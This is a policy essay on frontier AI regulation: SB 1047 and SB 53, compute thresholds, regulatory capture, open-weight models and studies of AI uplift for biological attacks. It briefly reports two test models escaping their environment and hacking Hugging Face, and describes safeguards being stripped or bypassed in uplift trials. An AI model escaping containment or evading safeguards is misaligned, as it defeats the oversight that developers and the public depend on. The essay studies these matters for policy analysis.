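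Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive praised Hassabis's plan. Bengio wanted independent audits and a clear timetable for making its AI tests compulsory. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped the new body would be operating before the end of the year. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that within days the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which the Treasury secretary had helped develop. FINRA's own record is less encouraging. Kahn reports that it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year, even though a consulting firm identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. A former head of enforcement said FINRA's fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

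FINRA has failed mostly by being too lenient with the companies that fund it. This kind of capture could leave the public exposed without keeping newcomers out. It can also occur alongside the kind that does keep newcomers out, if a body funded by the leading developers is lenient with them and strict with everyone else. Hassabis would put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, and would have the body eventually write its own secret tests. Both measures would help, but the developers would still fund the body.

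### A "DMV for AI"

The dispute over motives returned in August 2026. On a podcast co-hosted by David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, the investor Gavin Baker repeated a claim that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the argument that followed. Sacks again accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He compared a licensing agency to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), where American drivers queue for licences, and predicted that models would wait in long lines for approval while China went ahead. He wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI too powerful to spread widely, while his own side considered it "too powerful to centralize".

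Amodei answered on the social network X that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. California's 2025 transparency law, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. The testing he wanted would be stricter for the best models than for less capable ones. He also argued that AI concentrates power whether or not anyone regulates it, because the best models need so much computing power. He thought open-weight models help only somewhat, since people still need chips to run them. He added that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect the weak better than a mob does.

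The thresholds in Anthropic's framework support much of his answer. The duties would apply only to developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company with $20 million in revenue from the earlier example would almost certainly pay nothing. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a cost of $5 million would be about 1 per cent of revenue.

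But the cost could be much higher, because the framework also demands security strong enough to protect models that foreign governments want to steal. If the total came to $100 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 20 per cent of that revenue on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue was by then running at $65 billion a year according to Kahn, would spend about 0.15 per cent. The exemption protects small companies well but does little for a medium-sized company about to become a serious rival. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* similarly notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require.

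One provision clearly favours the leading developers. Anthropic wants developers covered by the law to have official channels for warning the agency and one another about distillation attacks, in which outsiders copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Preventing these attacks is good for safety because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But if distillation helps imitators keep up, stopping it would also weaken the competition that Goldstein and Salib rely on to keep prices down. Amodei's claim that his proposals burden frontier companies most is therefore doubtful for this provision, though it is fair for the testing rules.

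Kahn answers the general claim that regulation destroys competition by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its many rules for them. Restaurants are a poor comparison with an industry that has about four leading companies. His other example, carmaking, is closer because it is concentrated and heavily regulated, and he doubts that regulation is the main cause of the concentration. He also notes that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Those laws don't make Chinese developers wait for an American-style safety test, so Sacks's worry about delay remains. The seriousness of that worry depends on the length of the wait, which Hassabis had suggested could be up to 30 days.

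Sacks himself had said in July that Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. But once the proposed tests became compulsory, developers could not release a frontier model in the United States until it had passed them, so they would need clearance from a private body instead of a government agency.

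## California's SB 1047 and rules based on computing power

Any public or private body that tests frontier models first has to decide which models to test. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York kept the 10²⁶ threshold in the weaker laws they adopted in 2025, but by December 2026 some of the best models in the world fell below it.

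### Why lawmakers count operations

A law can't list future models by name or wait for their test results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for identifying the models to regulate by their training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and many capabilities can be used for harm as well as good. Developers also know roughly how much compute a model will need before they start training it, and outsiders can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. The paper recommends a threshold only as a first filter, which regulators should update and combine with other measures.

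For an ordinary language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token of training text, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters afterwards. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

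6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is some 16 times below 10²⁶. Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from April 2024, was about this size. The largest Llama model of that summer, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, still well under half the threshold.

The formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, text written by other models and distillation, and regulations often don't count the compute these methods use. If a company trains a huge model and uses its answers to train a small one, the small model can appear to have taken little compute to train.

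### Where 10²⁶ came from

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No company was known to have trained such a model, and outsiders estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold mainly separated future models from existing ones, and no experiment had shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁶. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its drafters evidently didn't think danger depended on computing power alone. The EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10²⁵.

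State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The law firm Foley (2024) noted that the bill's threshold and its definition of a large computing cluster mirrored those in Biden's order. Supporters presented the high threshold as protecting developers below it. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page supporting the bill, said the covered models would be substantially more powerful than any then in existence.

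Early versions of the bill covered more models. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed included models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations if their developers could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more. A developer could not be certain before training whether that clause applied. The legislature removed it and added the cost test, which appears in the version that the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee examined.

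The two remaining tests roughly coincided in 2024. A training chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second needs about 70 million hours to reach 10²⁶. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million. But if the price fell to $1 an hour, the same model would cost $70 million, which is below the bill's $100 million threshold, and would be exempt. From 2027 a state agency was to revise the number of operations every year, but it could not change the cost threshold, which would only rise with inflation. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would therefore have exempted more small developers and increasingly powerful models.

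### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) targeted "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Other harms of similar severity also counted. The bill included a rough test of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It offered little evidence for the harms, and its opening findings stated only that future AI "may" have the potential to create such threats.

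Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms. Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess it, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill prohibited releasing the model or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation. This would have barred a company from keeping a dangerous model in-house to write its software, a problem that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were debating two years later.

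From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year. The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

SB 1047 didn't require developers to get a licence or any other permission before releasing a model. The Attorney General could sue afterwards, or ask a court to order a developer to stop. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could be fined up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing cost $140 million, the limits would be $14 million and $42 million, though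 damages could have been far higher.

The rules on modified models were the most contested part of the bill. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became the legal developer of the result if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. That number of operations is nearly five times the total in the 70-billion-parameter example, and hardly any business spends so much on adapting a model. Below that level, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause critical harm.

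The bill's text is unclear about how far this went. Read literally, its definition of a modified copy excluded versions fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which would exclude almost anything a criminal might make. Yet developers had to test for the risks of modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

### Who wanted it

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 in August 2024, and the Senate by 30 to 9. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction, co-sponsored the bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to obey it.

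OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. So did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Andrew Ng and Jeremy Howard, who had attacked licensing the year before, opposed it too. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress took the unusual step of asking Newsom to veto a state bill, and Nancy Pelosi also came out against it. OpenAI argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California.

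In July, Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, including dropping a proposed new state agency and concentrating enforcement on companies that had caused harm or were about to. Wiener accepted many of the changes. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it wasn't certain.

### Were incumbents behind the bill?

Three of the largest AI companies opposed SB 1047, although critics said that it would consolidate power in the largest companies. In Stigler's version of regulatory capture, incumbents support strict rules to keep others out, but most of the incumbents here lobbied against the rules. The campaign for the bill came mainly from safety organisations, academics and a state senator.

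Companies can oppose a rule and still gain from it, as Google and Facebook did with the GDPR, and SB 1047's fixed costs would also have been a smaller burden for a bigger company. But every developer the bill covered was spending over $100 million on a single model. If lawyers, tests and audits had cost $5 million, they would have added less than 5 per cent to that, and a start-up below the bill's threshold would have paid nothing.

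Industry influence weakened the bill. Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring harm to the public interest, so whether the amendments and the veto qualify depends on whether California would have been better off with the stronger bill. Under this definition, it is hard to call the bill's defeat capture if you thought it would stifle research, or its passage capture if you thought it would prevent disasters.

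The exemption for small firms is a weaker defence against the worry about open-weight models. Many start-ups did not plan to train a frontier model but built products on one that Meta gave away. Meta could not control how others used a published model, but SB 1047 would have required it to consider how they might. If Meta had responded by keeping its next model private, firms exempt from every duty in the bill would still have lost their source of free models and would have had to buy access from companies that keep theirs private.

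Supporters could point to several limits on this burden. Reasonable care doesn't mean a guarantee, and a court would have compared a developer's precautions with those of its peers. After open-source developers objected, the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. A nine-member board, with one seat for the open-source community, would have approved the regulations. None of Meta's open models had reached the threshold.

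That last reassurance probably would not have held for long. The computing behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, a research publication. At that rate, a developer whose largest model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would pass 10²⁶ in about eight months. The bill was also partly meant to make developers somewhat reluctant to publish powerful models. Whether that was worth the loss to small firms depends on how much an open model would add to what attackers could already do, and in 2024 nobody had good evidence on this for models of that size.

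### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He argued that it would impose strict rules on large models even for trivial tasks but none on smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, which could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on new rules.

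Newsom's point about small models was good, and Biden's lower threshold for biological models had already allowed for it. But it supports covering more models, and the veto left them all uncovered. It is also inconsistent with the law Newsom signed a year later, which used the same 10²⁶ threshold.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* explains that he based the bill's disclosure rules on the recommendations of Newsom's experts. Newsom signed it that September. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which originally would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

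| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies with the main duties | All developers of covered models | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
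| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new frontier model. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Developers below the revenue line have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a model and reporting serious incidents. The law protects whistleblowers but doesn't require outside audits. New York's version adds an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois had enacted a broadly similar law by October 2026, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*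 (2026) describes.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act limits who may build frontier AI. Both mostly make companies disclose what the leading developers already did voluntarily. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53 and that the bill had lost safety and liability provisions.

The effect of that weakening became clearer in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, developers must report losing control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The public found out about the hack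 because OpenAI itself disclosed it.

SB 1047 would probably have required a report if the models were above its thresholds. It defined an incident to include a covered model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Wiener told Pho that the veto had been a mistake.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, in terms that closely resembled what had just happened to it. Still, OpenAI was an incumbent, and the duty it requested would fall first on itself. In November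 the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, the kind of rule he had vetoed two years earlier.

### Sacks's accusation

David Sacks made his best-known accusation of regulatory capture on 14 October 2025, about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

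Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 that September, so it had some influence on the law he was complaining about. It also stood to gain a little, because it already published most of what the law required and its rivals would now have to do the same. But it is hard to argue that SB 53 harms start-ups. Hardly any company with more than $500 million in revenue is a start-up, and very few smaller companies could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

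Sacks had a better case against the number of state laws than against this one. A company operating in California and New York has to meet different deadlines for reporting the same incident, and fifty such laws would be a real nuisance. But the nuisance would fall mainly on large companies as long as the thresholds stay as they are.

### When frontier models fall below the line

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both assumed that frontier models would soon take far more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In a note that Willison quoted in March 2025, the business professor Ethan Mollick reported Anthropic as saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below that level and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. But on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*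 (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken under 10²⁶ operations, and many had taken considerably less. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than computing to recent progress, and that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing Claude models used.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining. Another user replied that "most" does not rule out the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. Other companies' models may be well above 10²⁶. Our World in Data estimates 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest on record, but about half of the notable models in the underlying database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Outsiders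 overestimated the computing power used to train Claude, so their numbers for other companies may be wrong too.

The threshold has become a much less useful measure of danger. Goldstein and Salib's figure is that costs halve about every eight months. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell at that rate, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in December 2026, less than the 70-billion-parameter example. A Claude model below the threshold isn't a "frontier model" under SB 53, so California can't require a report on it, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful company could choose not to.

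A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, because companies keep spending more on their largest ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI also concluded that regulators would have to oversee many models or raise the threshold over time. A higher threshold would keep the number of covered models small but exempt even more of the efficient models that Kaplan described, while a lower one would cover those models and many smaller developers.

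The 10²⁶ threshold never limited entrants much, and it limits them less now that a newcomer can get close to the frontier while staying below the threshold. High costs keep out far more companies. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A $140 million training run would be less than 2 per cent of that quarter's spending. The rest goes to things such as experiments, unreleased models and answering customers, which a rival would also have to pay for.

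Anthropic's framework combines a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations with a test of revenue or research spending. This would cover more of the efficient models without burdening a university or a young company. It would still miss a small developer with a dangerous model, which was Newsom's objection in 2024. California's legislature removed a clause from SB 1047 that would have come closer to meeting that objection by covering any model expected to perform as well as one above the bill's computing threshold.

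## Open-weight models and the bioweapons argument

SB 1047 would have made Meta consider what strangers might do with its published models. The disaster people most often cite against publishing such models is a pandemic started by someone with no training in biology who downloads a model and asks it for help. In 2023 the evidence for this fear came from demonstrations without a comparison group. Controlled trials have since found that the models of 2023 gave attack planners no measurable benefit, and that those of mid-2025 gave novices in a laboratory at most a modest one. The models that anyone can download today are much stronger, and the evidence on them is mostly indirect.

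### Why a release is permanent

A model's weights are a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model on their own or rented computers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that a developer can stop distributing the file but can't withdraw the copies people already have, which they can pass on to others. Meta lost control of its first LLaMA model this way in March 2023, when the weights began circulating online days after the company had offered them only to approved researchers.

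A company that sells access to a closed model can screen each request, close an abuser's account and correct the model quickly. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see how people use it. The developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove the refusals with a modest amount of further training. The developer can also supply a separate filter that checks questions and answers, but users don't have to run it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, although a capable user could train the model on what is missing.

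The same features make open models useful. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and outside researchers can examine the model in ways that closed developers don't allow. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models let more people decide what a model should and shouldn't say. They expect open models to increase competition among companies that build products on them, but not among chipmakers.

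### Demonstrations without a comparison

In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI might be able to fill in the missing steps of a biological attack within two to three years. He also criticised the direction of open-source AI.

That autumn, Gopal and colleagues (2023) published the best-known attempt to test the fear on an open model. They asked hackathon participants to pose as attackers and question two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the one Meta had released and one with further training to remove its refusals. The original usually declined to help, while the altered version gave some participants nearly all the information they were looking for.

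The experiment showed that the safeguards were easy to remove, but no group attempted the same task with only a search engine, so the results didn't show that removing the safeguards made anyone more dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues note that accurate information about dangerous pathogens was already on the internet. A model that only repeats information found in an encyclopaedia adds little beyond convenience.

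### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as the additional risk to society compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps, which apply to a pandemic as follows:

1. **Identify the threat.** The feared attacker is a novice or a small group without a government's resources. A state weapons programme already employs biologists and has less need of a chatbot.
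2. **Measure the existing risk.** Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research organisation RAND, cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years. Only 36 used a biological weapon, and the median death toll was zero. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that advises the US government, argued that a lack of materials, equipment and hands-on skill would hinder most would-be users of AI in biology.
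3. **List the existing defences.** These include policing, controls on dangerous materials, checks by laboratory suppliers on their customers, and public health systems.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** This requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only the internet. To judge open release in particular, researchers also need to compare the open model with a closed one, whose safeguards may be weak too.
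5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.** Suppliers could check their customers more carefully, for example. But developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing most software, so a few months' delay in releasing a model would help less here than it did with Mythos Preview.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The largest is how quickly models will improve.

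Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The hackathon paper omitted four steps, including assessing the existing risk and providing evidence of marginal risk. They stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't establish that open models increase the danger. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still found that most evaluations failed to compare open models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

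The framework doesn't weigh an open model's benefits against its risks, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It can also mislead when developers apply it to one release after another. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10 per cent more likely to succeed than it was with the previous model. No single release looks serious, but after ten releases an attack is 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Every developer could truthfully say that its model added little to what was already available. A regulator therefore needs a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, as well as one that is updated as new models come out.

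### The first controlled studies

RAND's study, published in January 2024, made the missing comparison between attackers with and without AI models. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios and had seven weeks to write a plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams each also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together), so a plan had to be good in both respects to score well. One team scored 4.5 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it 2.37 overall.

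Teams with AI averaged 3.30, and teams without it averaged 3.52. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time. The experts considered none of the plans workable.

The study had only four internet-only teams, so it could have missed a substantial effect. It also tested models with their safeguards on. Several teams complained that one model refused so many questions that they went back to Google, which wouldn't happen with an open model modified not to refuse. But the best plan came from an extra team skilled at getting around safeguards, and its members did well mainly by reading the scientific literature. Their score of 5.24 is somewhat inflated, because the experts didn't discuss their plan as a group, and those discussions lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

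OpenAI reported its own study the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the accuracy of the students' answers by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described the result as "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

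### Better answers on screen

Two studies of models from around mid-2025 appeared in February 2026, with very different results. One tested novices at computers, and the other tested them in a laboratory.

In the computer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on eight sets of difficult problems, some for up to 13 hours. They had either several AI models or only the internet. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the problem sets without AI, and novices with AI did better than them on three.

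The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. AI gave no advantage on one problem set, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone working on it had been given the key scientific paper and did not need AI to find it. That would support Kapoor and colleagues' point about information that is already public, although mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable than the others.

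Nearly 90 per cent of the participants who had AI reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Most of the models they used were closed, so in mid-2025 an open model may not have been much more dangerous than a closed one of equal ability. Developers of closed models have since strengthened their safeguards, so the difference between open and closed release now matters more.

### Little difference in the laboratory

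The laboratory trial is the better test of the claim about novices, because an attacker has to make something, not just answer questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which the research group Active Site ran in summer 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together imitated making a virus. The staff who graded the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the trial is a better guide to open models than RAND's study.

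Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The participants with AI did slightly better on partial progress. They had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with anything from a small hindrance to a considerable benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

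The main comparison was weak because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably concludes that the result gives "some confidence" that AI did not have a large effect.

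The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. However, a real attacker might have more time and stronger motivation.

In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), a reanalysis of the trial based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on one task that began with a choice people could make entirely at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly but only 12 of them, or 21 per cent, then completed the task, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. But many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones.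 Only 29 had followed an approach that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench might have been as high as 41 per cent.

Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes, and give better answers to badly written questions. The 41 per cent is an upper estimate, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Novices may also still fail to carry out a newer model's better advice. But the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, that AI could never make up for a lack of experience.

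### What the developers found

Developers began acting on the danger before the laboratory results came out. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models, partly because novices in its own trial did about two and a half times as well at planning how to acquire a biological weapon with the model as without it. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier trials of this kind for having as few as eight to ten participants. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the "high" biological risk level in its safety rules. OpenAI argued that it wasn't acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding what safeguards were sufficient.

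Anthropic has also tested experts. In a 2026 trial it reported with Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates planned for a catastrophic scenario. Those with AI earned 64% of the available marks on average, against 37% for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. This gain was clearer than any in the 2024 studies, and it went to people who already had laboratory skills. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but each needs much less help. The 2025 laboratory trial doesn't show how much AI would add to experts' work.

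These were tests of closed models, whose developers could respond with filters and account bans. A company that considers those protections necessary can't publish the same model's weights without contradicting itself. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss. Before the release, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology. That version was still weaker than o3 and at most slightly better than the open models already available, so OpenAI went ahead. The test measured marginal risk and shared the weakness of that approach, because the baseline was whatever other developers had already published.

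### What old results say about new models

A null result, a finding of no statistically significant difference, applies only to the models and people tested. RAND didn't try to measure how far the models of 2023 were from being useful to an attacker, so its result couldn't show whether the danger was one year away or twenty. Positive results are more likely to hold for later models, because new models rarely lose abilities that old ones had.

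Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to the period between July 2025 and July 2026. The laboratory trial took place at the beginning of that period and gave his prediction little support. Models had improved a great deal by the end of the period, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials of more advanced models as future work. His prediction therefore remains neither proven nor refuted for novices in a laboratory.

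If open models lag closed ones in biology by roughly the four to seven months that the AI Security Institute estimated for cyberattacks, anyone can now download a model better than those in the 2025 trial. In that case, the trial's modest estimate of uplift may be too low for today's open models.

Time explains the lack of newer trials better than cost does. The Active Site trial occupied four people for over a year, and several generations of models can appear in that time, though the evaluation group METR (2026) thinks that later trials could be quicker. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, about 0.02 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

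Researchers also disagree about how much a laboratory result would reveal about real-world risk. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers poor protection. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, stresses that existing evaluations are far from an estimate of real-world risk. An attacker still needs the intention to kill, a place to work and a way to avoid the police. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high, a serious increase but much smaller than the uplift itself.

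The lack of a known AI-assisted mass attack is weak reassurance. At the historical rate of 36 attacks in 50 years, two or three would have occurred between Llama 2's release in July 2023 and the end of 2026 without any help from AI. If AI had doubled that rate, there would have been about five, a difference that chance could easily hide. Attacks that kill thousands are far rarer, so a few years without one provide almost no evidence about whether the risk has changed.

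### Washington decides to monitor

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published the government's main review of open-weight models, which President Biden had requested in a 2023 executive order. The agency judged the models by their marginal risk and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting them at that time. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and be ready to act if the risk grew.

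That was sensible given the evidence, since the best available studies, by RAND and OpenAI, had found almost nothing. But nobody can reverse a release, so if monitoring reveals a dangerous ability only after a developer publishes the weights, it's too late for the government to restrict them. The policy can work only if officials test the leading closed models and use the results to predict what open ones will be able to do some months later.

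The 2024 recommendation was not legally binding. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to publish open models. The government continued to test such models, including Kimi K3, without restricting their release. However, Masnick (2026) reported on the technology site Techdirt that in July 2026 the administration was considering limits on open-weight models.

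### A power to block releases

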